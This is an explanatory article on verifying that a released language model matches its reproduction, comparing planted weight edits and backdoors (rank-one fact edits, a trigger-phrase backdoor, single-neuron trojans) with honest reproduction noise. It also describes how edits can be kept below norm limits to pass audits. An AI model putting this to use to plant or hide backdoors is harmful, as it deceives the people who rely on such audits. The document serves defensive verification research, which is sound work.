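# Telling a planted weight edit from honest reproduction noise by the size and shape of the weight difference

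## What the verifier holds and what has to be decided

Training verification means checking that a machine-learning model came from the data and procedure its developer declared. The most direct method is to repeat the training and compare the results. Verification is needed because many organisations get their models from others or outsource the training, and whoever runs the training can add behaviour that ordinary tests miss. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on this threat. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), defines AI trojans as hidden backdoors that someone deliberately embeds in a model and that lie dormant until a specific trigger appears in the input.

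Suppose a developer publishes a language model along with its training data, code and settings, and a verifier retrains the model from them. The verifier then has two sets of weights (the model's parameters), one released by the developer and one reproduced. If training were perfectly repeatable, any mismatch between them would prove that something was wrong. In practice they differ even when everybody was honest, because tiny differences in computer arithmetic grow over a long training run, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains for graphics processors (GPUs). So the verifier has to decide whether honest causes account for the whole mismatch.

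The verifier has to make this judgement unless the developer cooperated from the start by logging certain rounding decisions during training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer keep such a log. An auditor who copied the logged decisions on a different type of GPU got exactly the same weights, both for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model.

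Even so, a verifier with a reproduction has a closer reference than most people who inspect weights, since the reproduction should differ from an untampered release only by chance. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, try to recover a planted fact from the edited model alone. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the auditor only the base model the suspect was fine-tuned from and a handful of clean models for calibration. A reproduction may still not be enough for very large models. In the IARPA programme, weight analysis did best on smaller models with reference sets, and Reese and colleagues report that it weakened badly on large, complex ones.

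### What the weights consist of

A language model is a long list of matrices. It turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds two corrections to the vector.

The first correction comes from attention, which lets one position in the text draw on earlier positions. A query matrix and a key matrix settle how much each earlier position counts, a value matrix picks out what to take from it, and an output matrix writes the result back. The second comes from the MLP, or feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Its up projection expands the vector into a longer one, whose entries are the neurons. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each neuron, and the down projection brings the vector back to its original length. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write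 the layer as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l), with m(l) = W_proj σ( W_fc γ( a(l) + h(l−1) ) ).

Here h is the running vector, a is the attention correction, and m is the MLP correction. W_fc is the up projection, W_proj is the down projection, σ is the nonlinear function, and γ is a rescaling step. Many newer models also have a gate matrix beside the up projection, which makes seven matrices per layer. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) counts 168 such matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model.

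### The weight difference and the decision

For each matrix, the weight difference D is the released matrix minus the reproduced one. It has two possible parts:

D = E + N.

N is the reproduction noise, which arises even when both parties train honestly. E is the planted edit, which someone made deliberately and did not disclose. Both are defined relative to the weights that the developer's own run would have produced without tampering. E is the released matrix minus this untampered matrix, and N is the untampered matrix minus the reproduction. The verifier never sees the untampered matrix and can measure only D, so the decision is whether D is N alone or N plus E.

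Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) face the same choice in *SciCheck*, a scheme that lets one scientist check another's training run. Two honest runs never end in the same weights, so the scheme tests whether a run looks like something the declared procedure would produce. The test can reject an honest run (a false positive) or accept a dishonest one (a false negative). Making it stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

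The equation leaves out a third possibility, that the developer described the recipe wrongly but meant no harm. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that call software tools, relies on a clean comparison model trained with the suspect's recipe. It concedes that a model's published description can misstate the recipe, and that how much mismatch its audit can tolerate is untested. In Khilar's experiments, a recipe mismatch led the test to flag 2 of 6 clean models. Correcting for the overall size of the change reduced that to 0 of 6.

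Three different subtractions appear in the research on this subject, and a result about one need not hold for another. Most papers study a fine-tuned model minus its base model, the starting point before the extra training. That difference contains everything the training taught, and it can be large: across seven released pairs that Altaf measured, it came to between 1% and 13% of the size of the weights. The verifier's D is a released model minus its reproduction. If both runs started from the same base B, the release is B + U₁ + E and the reproduction is B + U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are what honest training added in each run. Subtracting gives

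D = (U₁ − U₂) + E.

The subtraction cancels the base and whatever the two runs learned alike. The difference between two honest reruns is U₁ − U₂, with no E term. Two such runs form an honest pair, and a verifier uses honest pairs to learn what N looks like.

A verifier who subtracts the wrong base weights may not notice the mistake. Altaf compared a released instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with the main release of its supposed base and found that the two sets of weights were uncorrelated, so they did not share even a random starting point. Their difference was still concentrated in the way an ordinary fine-tuning update is, and Altaf caught the mistake only by checking the correlation separately.

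### Four measures on a 3-by-3 example

Here are three differences between 3-by-3 matrices. The first represents scattered noise, the second is a rank-one matrix, and the third is a change to a single entry.

```
 scattered         rank-one        single entry

  2   2  -2         2   2   2         6   0   0
  2  -2   2         2   2   2         0   0   0
 -2   2   2         2   2   2         0   0   0
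```

The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. That sum is 9 × 4 = 36 for the first two matrices and 6² = 36 for the third, so all three have norm 6 and the verifier cannot tell them apart by size alone.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. Any matrix can be written as a sum of pieces, each a column vector times a row vector. The singular values are the strengths of those pieces, listed from largest to smallest, and the rank is the number of them above zero. Multiplying the scattered matrix by its transpose gives a matrix with 12 on the diagonal and −4 everywhere else. The eigenvalues of that product are 16, 16 and 4, so the singular values of the scattered matrix are their square roots, 4, 4 and 2. The rank-one matrix is the column (1, 1, 1) times the row (2, 2, 2), and its only nonzero singular value is the product of their lengths, √3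 × √12 = 6.

Plain rank is fragile, because adding a little noise to a rank-one matrix gives it full rank. Stable rank, the squared norm divided by the squared largest singular value, is less sensitive to noise. It is 36/16 = 2.25 for the scattered matrix and 36/36 = 1 for the other two. On real models, Altaf counted the singular values above 1% of the largest and got 97% of full rank for a fine-tuning update and 99.6% for pure noise, which is almost no difference. The stable rank of the same update was 4.5 times lower than that of noise.

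Sparsity is the share of entries that changed at all, and it is what separates the second matrix from the third.

| Arrangement | Norm | Singular values | Rank | Stable rank | Changed entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 6 | 4, 4, 2 | 3 | 2.25 | 9 of 9 |
| Rank-one | 6 | 6, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 of 9 |
| Single entry | 6 | 6, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 9 |

Unchanged entries are not suspicious in themselves. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away small changes, and Altaf found that 52% of the entries did not change in one late training stage of OLMo 2.

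The layer profile records how the squared norm of the weight difference is divided among a model's matrices, so it needs more than one matrix. Suppose the toy model has three layers with one 3-by-3 matrix each. If noise of total norm 6 spreads evenly over the layers, each layer gets 12 of the total squared norm of 36, or one third. If the only change is the rank-one matrix in the second layer, that layer gets all 36 and the others get 0, though the total norm is still 6.

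### Why a size limit invites small edits

The simplest rule would accept any release whose difference stays below some limit. *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) uses such a rule for single training steps. An auditor repeats the step, measures the distance between the two sets of weights, and compares it with a limit based on the distances among honest runs. The limit has to be higher than the noise to avoid rejecting honest developers, so an edit passes if it keeps the total difference below that limit. A developer who knows the recipe can also run pairs of honest runs, estimate the limit, and make the edit small enough to pass.

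The edit does not have to be very small to be hard to detect by size. If E and N are unrelated, their squared norms roughly add, so an edit one tenth the size of the noise lengthens the difference by about half a percent. Seddik and colleagues judge earlier replay checks ineffective against small-norm changes, among which they count backdoors. They propose checking each step as it happens, before noise has built up, but a verifier who gets only the finished model has to deal with the noise of the whole run.

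A norm also discards information. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OVIG* that it sums errors over all entries, so a faint change everywhere and a strong change in a few places can have the same norm. They also show that two weight changes with the same norm can alter the training gradient (the signal that steers each update) by very different amounts, depending on their direction. In their tests, an attack designed to stay within the limits got past Proof-of-Learning, an older replay check based on weight distances, even when the check was given evidence from every step.

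Khilar found a related weakness in rules that used the size of a layer's change to choose which layers to inspect, and wrote that such a rule gives the attacker "a dial". An attacker could leave the early layers untouched while installing a backdoor, then train them on clean data until their changes reached anywhere from 25% to 86% of the usual size, and the backdoor kept working throughout.

Higher-precision arithmetic helps when the verifier can use it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) examines tampering with activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce an answer. In a common 16-bit format, harmful perturbations fall within or near ordinary recomputation error, and almost no error limit catches them without also rejecting a lot of honest work. With 64-bit numbers, the recomputation error becomes negligible. This works for short recomputations, but noise has far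 longer to grow during a full retraining.

### Whether shape can expose what size conceals

The question is then whether the verifier can find E from its shape when its norm is smaller than that of N. The toy example shows that either answer is possible. Suppose the scattered matrix is the noise and the edit adds 1 to every entry. The edit is a rank-one matrix of norm 3, half the norm of the noise, and the singular values of the sum are 5, 4 and 4. The largest is now above every singular value of the noise alone. If the edit instead subtracts 1 from every entry, the singular values are 4, 4 and 1, and none stands out. The norm also drops to about 5.7, below that of the noise alone, because the edit has cancelled some of the noise.

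Such cancellation matters much less in matrices of realistic size, where noise spreads over many more directions and is weak in each. For a random m-by-n matrix, Altaf gives a stable rank close to mn/(√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the side length for a square matrix. A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix therefore has a stable rank of about 256, and its largest singular value is only about one sixteenth of its norm. A rank-one edit with an eighth of the noise's norm would be twice as strong as the strongest direction in the noise.

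That calculation assumes the noise has no structure, which probably makes the verifier's task look easier than it is. Altaf warns that any difference between two trained matrices is more concentrated than random numbers are. Honest reproduction noise may therefore have strong directions too, and the verifier can only find out how strong they are by measuring honest pairs.

How much shape helps also depends on the edit, and three kinds cover most of the published methods.

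A rank-one edit changes a single fact in a model by adding the product of one column and one row to one matrix. ROME, a method introduced by Meng and colleagues, makes this change in the down projection of a middle layer. It can, for example, make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris.

A fine-tuned backdoor comes from further training on examples that pair a trigger with the hidden behaviour, so the change can spread across every matrix the training updates. One of Khilar's test models answers questions about capital cities correctly until the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", and then agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests.

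A localized trojan alters only a small number of individual weights or neurons. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), one language model edits the weights of another. A backdoor in Llama-3.2-1B there required changing one neuron, which has 6,144 parameters, or 0.0005% of the model.

These kinds overlap. The editing model in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* also arrived at dense rank-one updates as a way to install backdoors, so a verifier who suspects a backdoor cannot assume it will have the spread-out form that fine-tuning produces.

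## Measuring honest reproduction noise first

In published measurements on honest pairs, N ranges from exactly zero to more than the norm of the weights. Most of this variation comes from how much of the training the verifier repeats and whether its arithmetic can match the developer's bit for bit.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. *Hawkeye* gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504, then adding 1, gives 1. If −65,504 and 1 are added first, the computer rounds the sum to −65,504 because the format can't represent −65,503, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

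Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind, and training consists mostly of matrix products. A GPU splits the work among thousands of threads and combines the partial results. Srivastava and colleagues explain that GPU models with different numbers of compute units split the work differently, and that differences in memory speed change the order of operations. The chips also differ in how they accumulate and round inside a single instruction. In another *Hawkeye* example, the product of two four-entry vectors should be 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020, but its L40S returns 0.

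In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) list several things besides addition order that change with the hardware and that they had to remove to make a training run repeatable everywhere. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat numbers very close to zero as zero, while Nvidia's keep them. Random-number generators given the same seed produce different sequences on different platforms, and ordinary data loaders deliver the training text in a different order when the number of GPUs changes.

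The last two are more serious than rounding because they change the training itself. Srivastava and colleagues encountered the random-number problem with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Given the same seed, five types of Nvidia GPU produced the same random numbers only when generating up to 40,960 at a time. A verifier who copies the developer's seed may therefore unknowingly follow a different training recipe.

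Donaghy and colleagues also distinguish determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, while a reproducible one also gives the same bits on different hardware. The deterministic mode in common training software provides only determinism, and it is slower. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, put the slowdown at about 15% for one widely used library, which normally runs with the mode off. Without this mode, even two runs on the same machine can give different results.

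### How training enlarges a rounding error

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly identical training runs diverge. Three copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters were trained from the same initial weights, with the same seed, code and settings. Two copies ran on one machine and the third on another machine with the same model of GPU. After one step, 93 to 96 of the model's 99 weight tensors (its matrices and vectors) differed between copies. The distance between two copies grew from 0.00025% of the norm of the weights after that step to about 2% by step 100, an 8,000-fold increase.

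The second machine made almost no difference. At step 100, copies trained on the same machine were 1.9% apart, and copies trained on different machines were 2.0% apart. The training log printed the loss to only four digits, and the printed values first differed somewhere between step 7 and step 26, so two runs can have logs that look identical while nearly all their weights differ.

An older experiment shows how small a change can start this process. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier, then trained it again after changing only one weight, by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first pass through the data and by more than 10 points after the third, before both settled at about 90%. Over 100 such runs, the one-bit change caused roughly as much variation in final performance as a new random initialization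 or a new data order. Summers and Dinneen found no such instability in a single-layer model, whose whole training path stayed close to the original.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, and added a small perturbation to one copy. Both copies then trained to the end with identical data, identical random choices and deterministic arithmetic, so any final difference came from the perturbation. The team measured the distance between the weights and the loss barrier, which is the largest rise in loss along the straight line between the two networks' weights. A high barrier means that the networks have reached separate solutions.

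Most of the tests used ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a high barrier at the end. The same perturbations had much less effect once 0.5% of training had passed. Halfway through, only a perturbation of about a tenth of the network's initial scale produced any barrier. A gentler start to training and a wider, shallower network each reduced the instability at initialization, but even together they did not remove it.

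Two of their findings bear on the size of N. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, although a simple linear model of training predicts that it would, and it followed nearly the same curve whatever the size of the initial perturbation. The final distance is therefore a poor guide to the size of the original rounding error, which is consistent with Chang and colleagues getting similar results on one machine and on two.

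Their language model results also show that the early growth cannot last. The distance grew 8,000-fold in about 100 steps, doubling roughly every eight. At that pace, the copies would have been as far apart as two unrelated models before step 150. But in a full-length run, Chang and colleagues found that the distance at step 2,500 was still only 86% of the distance between runs from different seeds.

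The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so two networks could learn the same thing with their neurons arranged differently. Subtracting their weights would then give a large difference that came only from the ordering, and a verifier could remove that part of the noise by reordering the neurons. Kwok and colleagues looked for a reordering that would line up their two networks, but it did not lower the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different things.

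The two studies of small networks disagree on whether the beginning of training is special. Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then switched on a source of randomness, and still found nearly the full variation in final accuracy. The results probably differ because Kwok and colleagues disturbed the network once, whereas Summers and Dinneen left the randomness on for the rest of training. Rounding differences also recur at every step, so a verifier's situation is closer to Summers and Dinneen's design. But they measured the spread of accuracy, not the distance between weights, and a late start does seem to reduce that distance, as repeated fine-tuning runs show below.

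### From exact replay to a new seed

Distances from different models are comparable only after dividing by the norm of the weights, and this relative distance has a natural reference point. For two weight vectors w₁ and w₂ with an angle θ between them,

‖w₁ − w₂‖² = ‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² − 2 ‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖ cos θ.

If both weight vectors have the same length and the angle between them is θ, the relative distance is √(2 − 2 cos θ). Unrelated vectors with very many entries are almost exactly perpendicular, so cos θ is close to 0 and the relative distance is close to √2, or about 1.41. A pair of runs at 1.41 is therefore as far apart as two unrelated models. Larger values require weights that point in opposite directions or differ a lot in length.

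**Exact replay.** N can also be zero. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fine-tuned models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix. They did three 300-step runs each on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and one on Qwen2.5-14B. They then restored the stored checkpoints and repeated all 2,100 steps. Every weight matched bit for bit.

Under those conditions D equals E, and a single changed bit is evidence. But the conditions are demanding. The developer must have used deterministic arithmetic from the beginning. Together with the record-keeping, this made training a 7B model 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the text sequences. The verifier needs the same type of GPU and the same software. Besides the weights, the checkpoints must include the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position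 in the data.

Donaghy and colleagues removed the need for matching hardware by fixing the order of every sum and the order of the data. They pretrained a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose steps anyone can repeat exactly on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple chips. Repeating the whole run on one machine is not feasible, so they publish a checkpoint every 100 steps and ask many auditors to check different steps. Releases such as OLMo and Pythia include the data and the recipe but, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, don't let others repeat the training exactly, so a verifier of those models has to deal with noise.

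**The same seed on another GPU.** In an early measurement of this noise, Srivastava and colleagues found that training was exactly reproducible on one type of GPU with deterministic settings, but diverged between types. Over 10 pairs of models, the average distance between the weights was 1.1 ± 0.07 when only the GPU type differed and 133.2 ± 9 when the data order differed. The models' outputs were 0.26 apart in the first case and 5.3 in the second.

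The paper's table does not identify which of two models it describes: ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters trained from random weights, or GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters and was only fine-tuned. The table also gives only absolute distances, so they can't be expressed as a share of the weights. It does show that, in that experiment, changing the data order moved the weights about 120 times as far as changing the GPU type. However, hardware noise is far from negligible when larger models are trained for longer.

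**Repeated post-training.** Chang and colleagues took pretrained language models with 1 billion parameters and trained them further, first on example answers and then on preferences between answers. Repeating this training with the same seed produced weights 6.40 away from those of the first run. A new seed, which changed only the order of the examples, produced weights 34.3 away, which is about 5 times as far, not 120 times.

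They later changed how the software divided its work among the GPUs in the first stage, which altered only the order and grouping of sums. Twelve models were trained under both arrangements, and the two versions of each model ended 8.97 apart on average. The distances ranged from 7.43 to 10.31, depending on which pretrained model the training had started from. The single earlier repeat had given a distance of 6.40, and only 2 of the 12 pairs stayed within 1.25 times that. One honest pair is therefore a poor guide to the spread, and any size limit based on it would be too strict.

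The same study contains a case very close to the verifier's, in which an outside party reproduces a released model. The research institute Ai2 had released a version of OLMo 2 1B after its first post-training stage, and Chang and colleagues repeated that stage from the published recipe. Their result was 15.6 away from Ai2's, while two of their own runs with different seeds were 47.9 apart. For the second stage, they started from Ai2's model and ended 1.72 away from Ai2's result, about the same as the 1.67 between two of their own runs of that stage with identical seeds.

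Their first attempt used the starting weights named in the model's description and ended up 4,955 away from Ai2's model, because Ai2 had started from a different branch of the same repository. This is apparently the mismatch that Altaf noticed in the released OLMo 2 weights. The distance of 4,955 also gives a rough scale for the smaller ones. If the two models were unrelated and had about the same norm, that norm was about 4,955/√2, or 3,500. The honest difference of 15.6 is then about 0.4% of the norm, and the 1.72 about 0.05%.

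**Repeated pretraining.** Noise grows far larger when the verifier has to start from random weights. Chang and colleagues tested this with DataDecide, a collection of language models that Ai2 released with their data and intermediate checkpoints but without the training settings. They reconstructed the settings from Ai2's code but could not match the GPU type or the exact software versions. A verifier would often have the same difficulty.

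They could, however, check that the two runs started from the same weights. Their starting weights matched the released ones exactly in all 99 tensors. With any other seed, only the normalization weights matched, because those always start at one. They also tested the data order, because a model predicts text it has just trained on unusually well. Each released model with 150 million parameters had a clearly lower loss on the last 50 batches of the reconstructed order than on the last 50 of any other order. Checks like these let a verifier rule out a wrong seed before attributing a large difference to noise.

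Before the expensive runs, Chang and colleagues rebuilt a model with 150 million parameters. They had predicted that its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, would stay within 1% of the released model's on eleven sets of text. The largest gap was 4.7%, so under their own rule they had to stop and find out why. They trained the model again for 7,500 steps with the same seed, code and settings. Over that period, the largest gap between their own two runs ranged from 2.6% to 15.6%, while the gap between the reproduction and the release ranged from 2.1% to 4.5%. They learned only from this second run that the 1% limit was too tight for honest runs.

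Comparing the weights led to the same conclusion. At step 1,250, the relative distance was 1.12 between their own two runs and 1.15 between the reproduction and the release. Runs from different seeds were 1.41 apart, the value expected for unrelated weights.

For the model with 1 billion parameters, they completed two full reruns of 69,369 steps. At the end, the reruns were 1.32 apart, and each was 1.34 from the released model. The cosine between the first rerun and the released model was 0.110, for which the formula gives a distance of √(2 − 0.22) = 1.33, close to the measured 1.34. Released models from different seeds had a cosine of 0.0004 and were 1.42 apart, slightly above √2, presumably because their lengths are not exactly equal.

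After full pretraining from the same starting weights and data, an honest reproduction is almost unrelated to the release. The norm of N is larger than the norm of the weights. Most of this distance appears early. At step 2,500, less than 4% of the way through training, the first rerun was already at 86% of the distance between different seeds, and it ended at 94%.

Ordinary quality measures do not reveal any of this. The two reruns had held-out losses of 2.649 and 2.652, against an average of 2.655 for the three released models. But after identical safety training, the success rates of individual jailbreak prompts correlated at 0.844 between runs with the same pretraining seed and 0.814 between runs with different seeds, compared with 0.985 between two copies of the same pretrained model. Reusing the seed therefore does little to reproduce the same model, in behaviour or in weights.

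| What differs between the runs | Training repeated | Distance | Distance for a new seed or data order | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | LoRA fine-tuning, 7B–14B | 0 | – | 0% | Xia and colleagues |
| GPU type | ResNet-50 or GPT-2 | 1.1 | 133.2 | 0.8% | Srivastava and colleagues |
| Rounding on the same hardware | Post-training, 1B | 6.40 | 34.3 | 19% | Chang and colleagues |
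| Division of work among GPUs | Post-training, 1B | 8.97 | 34.6 | 26% | Chang and colleagues |
| Rounding on the same hardware | Pretraining, 1B | 1.32 (relative) | 1.42 (relative) | 93% | Chang and colleagues |
| Hardware and software | Pretraining, 1B | 1.34 (relative) | 1.42 (relative) | 94% | Chang and colleagues |

The share column is the one to compare across rows, because the distances in the upper part of the table are absolute. For the small models and post-training, the new seed changes only the data order. In the pretraining rows, it also changes the initialization.

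These sources report no pretraining weight distance that separates the effect of data order from that of initialization. Chang and colleagues trained one model with the initialization of one release and the data order of another, and a second model with the reverse combination, but they compared the models' behaviour rather than their weights. The correlation between jailbreak success rates was 0.822 for models sharing only the initialization, 0.822 for models sharing only the data order, and 0.823 for models sharing neither. In weight distance, runs that share both are 1.34 apart and runs that share neither are 1.42 apart, so a pair that shares only one probably falls in the narrow range between.

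The choice of starting point matters much more. A verifier who starts from published pretrained weights and repeats only the post-training faces noise of perhaps half a percent of the weights, judging by the OLMo 2 comparison, whereas repeating pretraining produces noise of more than 100%. But starting from the published weights hides any edit the developer made before that point, because the edit is in both sets of weights and the subtraction cancels it.

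Honest pairs also take a lot of compute. Each 1-billion-parameter pretraining rerun took about 745 H200 GPU-hours, or four days on eight GPUs. Producing an honest pair on the verifier's own hardware doubles the compute needed for the reproduction. For 7-billion-parameter models, Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that needed about 15,000 GPU-hours per run on the older A100. Verifiers of large models will usually have to estimate N from very few pairs.

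### What shape the noise has

These sources report distances over all the weights together, along with losses, predictions and behaviour. They do not report the singular values of an honest difference, its norm in each layer or the distribution of its entries. The shape of N for a language model must therefore be inferred, and the inferences mostly count against the convenient assumption that honest noise resembles independent random numbers. Testing that assumption would take all three missing measurements, to check whether every matrix has full rank, no direction is much stronger than the rest, and the entries follow a bell curve.

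**Rank.** Honest noise does not always have full rank. LoRA writes the trained matrix as

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A,

where W₀ is the frozen matrix, α is a scaling constant, and the product BA has rank r at most. Suppose two honest runs do not replay exactly and end with B₁A₁ and B₂A₂. Their difference is (α/r)(B₁A₁ − B₂A₂), which has rank 2r at most. Xia and colleagues use r = 8 in their main set-up, so an honest difference there could have no more than 16 nonzero singular values in a matrix with thousands of rows. A verifier who expected full-rank noise would take it for something planted. When fine-tuning updates all the weights there is no such strict limit, but updates of that kind also concentrate in a few directions, and the difference between two of them may do so as well.

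After full pretraining, the weights of the release and the reproduction are nearly perpendicular, so N is close to the difference between two separately trained models. Its singular values therefore depend on the structure of trained matrices, and training produces directions with large singular values even when there is nothing to learn.

*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) shows this for a two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training method, which updates the weights after each example or small batch. The correct answer depends on only a few directions in the input. The paper separates the first layer's weights into the part along those directions and the part perpendicular to them. One might expect the perpendicular part to stay random, because the inputs in those directions are pure noise and carry no information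 about the answer.

It does not stay random, and the reason is visible in the update rule. With F for the perpendicular part, k for the number of neurons and η for the step size, each training example changes the weights by

F(t+1) = F(t) − (η/k) v gᵀ.

Each update is a rank-one matrix, the product of the column v and the row gᵀ. The row gᵀ is the random part of the input. The column v has one entry per neuron, and every entry contains the network's error on that example as a factor. Some of v is random and averages out over many examples, but the part that depends on the correct answer has a consistent structure across neurons and builds up. Demir and Doğan prove that this accumulated part makes some directions stand out from the rest.

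The effect is large. In simulations with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the largest eigenvalue of FFᵀ, which is the square of the largest singular value of F, averaged 63.3 over five seeds. The theoretical upper edge for the random matrix at the start of training is 4. The strongest direction therefore had a singular value of about 8, compared with 2 for a random matrix. Demir and Doğan also state that this direction holds about 5.5% of the squared norm, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 18, compared with about 250 for a random matrix of that size.

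Subtracting two such matrices would not necessarily remove these directions. Suppose each of two runs has one direction of strength 8 above a random background that reaches 2. If the backgrounds are unrelated, the background of the difference reaches about 2 × √2, or 2.8. If the strong directions are also unrelated, both survive at about 8, and the difference contains two outliers even though neither run was edited. The outliers cancel only to the extent that both runs produced the same direction with the same strength. Demir and Doğan study single runs and do not subtract their weights, so their results do not show how much would cancel. Their network is also far simpler than a language model and sees each example only once. Their results do show that an outlier is not in itself a sign of tampering, which matters for any test that compares D with a random-matrix model of noise.

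The first training step already spreads noise to almost every tensor. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the few tensors that still matched after that step were normalization weights in the model's last layers. Honest noise from a full run is therefore unlikely to leave most of a model unchanged, except where rounding to a 16-bit format hides the differences.

It is less clear how evenly the noise N spreads across the matrices. The cosine of 0.110 after pretraining fits two different layer profiles. Every matrix may keep a small part of what the runs had in common, or a few matrices that hold about 11% of the squared norm may end up nearly identical while the others become unrelated. In the second case, those few matrices would have very little noise, so an edit there would be much easier to see than the total distance suggests. Even if all matrices become equally unrelated, N will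 be larger in those with larger norms.

These studies don't show whether the entries of N follow a bell curve. If extreme values are more common than in a bell curve, some honest entries would look like deliberate edits to individual weights.

Researchers could fill much of this gap without training new models. For each of 25 data recipes, DataDecide includes three 1-billion-parameter models trained identically except for the seed. Chang and colleagues also published the weights of their post-trained models, including pairs that started from the same pretrained model and differ only in the order of the later training examples. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's, matrix by matrix, would give the singular values, layer profiles and entry distributions of honest differences caused by a new seed or data order. Noise from hardware alone could have a different shape, and measuring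 it would require repeated runs with the same seed.

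## Comparing norms, for the whole model and then matrix by matrix

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the test that compares the total norm of the weight difference with a limit, as part of a scheme that lets a developer prove it did the training it claims.

### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps and records the settings, the examples used in each step, and a hash of those examples (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change). The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look like draws from the declared random distribution. Then, for each pass through the data, the verifier picks the intervals in which the weights moved furthest. For each interval, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the k steps and measures the distance from the result to the developer's next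 checkpoint. Every distance must stay within a tolerance δ. Jia and colleagues check the largest moves because honest updates tend to be small, whereas a forger who skips work is likely to leave a large jump between two checkpoints.

The tolerance must be larger than any error that honest repetition produces and smaller than d_ref, the average distance between two models trained independently on the same data with different starting weights and data orders. Dividing an error by d_ref gives a scale on which 0 means an exact match and 1 means the repetition reproduced nothing specific to the original run.

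For ResNet-20, trained for 200 passes through a standard set of small images, d_ref was 71.4. Repeating a single step gave an error of 0.001 on the normalized scale. Repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and data order gave 0.955. Deterministic operations reduced that to 0.569 but gave no such reduction for the larger ResNet-50, probably because the software's deterministic mode does not control that model's main source of randomness. The 0.955 result is close to the 94% that Chang and colleagues found for language-model pretraining five years later.

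Jia and colleagues explain the result by treating hardware noise as a fresh random term in every step. The uncertainty about the final weights (their entropy) then grows in proportion to the number of steps, so their verifier repeats short intervals and never the whole run. With one checkpoint per pass through the data, the error stayed well below 1. Even with short intervals, a tolerance is not a guarantee. Srivastava and colleagues point out that other researchers have shown that forged training records can pass such checks.

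A short interval does not always allow a tight tolerance either. In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues divide the error by how far the weights moved during the interval:

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖.

Here w is the starting checkpoint, ŵ is the verifier's result, and w′ is what the trainer submitted. The tolerance δ is ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest run. For a small image classifier whose GPU operations were not exactly repeatable, δ ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across runs. The smallest values caused some false alarms, and large ones let forgeries through. In one case the trainer had computed only the first 35 of an interval's 50 steps, but the interval passed because the error was 0.58 and that verifier's δ was 0.65.

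Exact replay, where possible, needs no tolerance, and Xia and colleagues report no false alarms in 15,000 clean traces. A verifier who has only the finished weights of an ordinary release must allow for noise over the whole run, because the run can be checked only as a single interval.

### How large an edit the total can hide

The norm of the whole difference follows from

‖D‖² = ‖N‖² + ‖E‖² + 2⟨N, E⟩,

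where ⟨N, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the edit has nothing to do with the noise, these products are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel. In very large models the cancellation is almost complete. At a cosine of 0.0004, the value Chang and colleagues found between models from different seeds, and with an edit one tenth the size of the noise, the last term would be less than 1% of the edit's own contribution.

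Dropping the last term and writing ε for ‖E‖/‖N‖ gives

‖D‖ / ‖N‖ = √(1 + ε²), or about 1 + ε²/2 for a small edit.

This is why a 10% edit changes the total by half a percent. The edit's size is squared, so halving it cuts its effect on the total to a quarter.

The verifier would also have to know ‖N‖ to within half a percent, and honest pairs vary much more than that. Srivastava and colleagues measured hardware distances of 1.1 ± 0.07, a spread of about 6%. With that spread, an edit has to reach 36% of the noise norm to raise the total by one standard deviation, 52% to raise it by two, and 65% to raise it by three. A rise of one standard deviation would still be weak evidence, since about one honest pair in six would be at least that high if the distances follow a bell curve.

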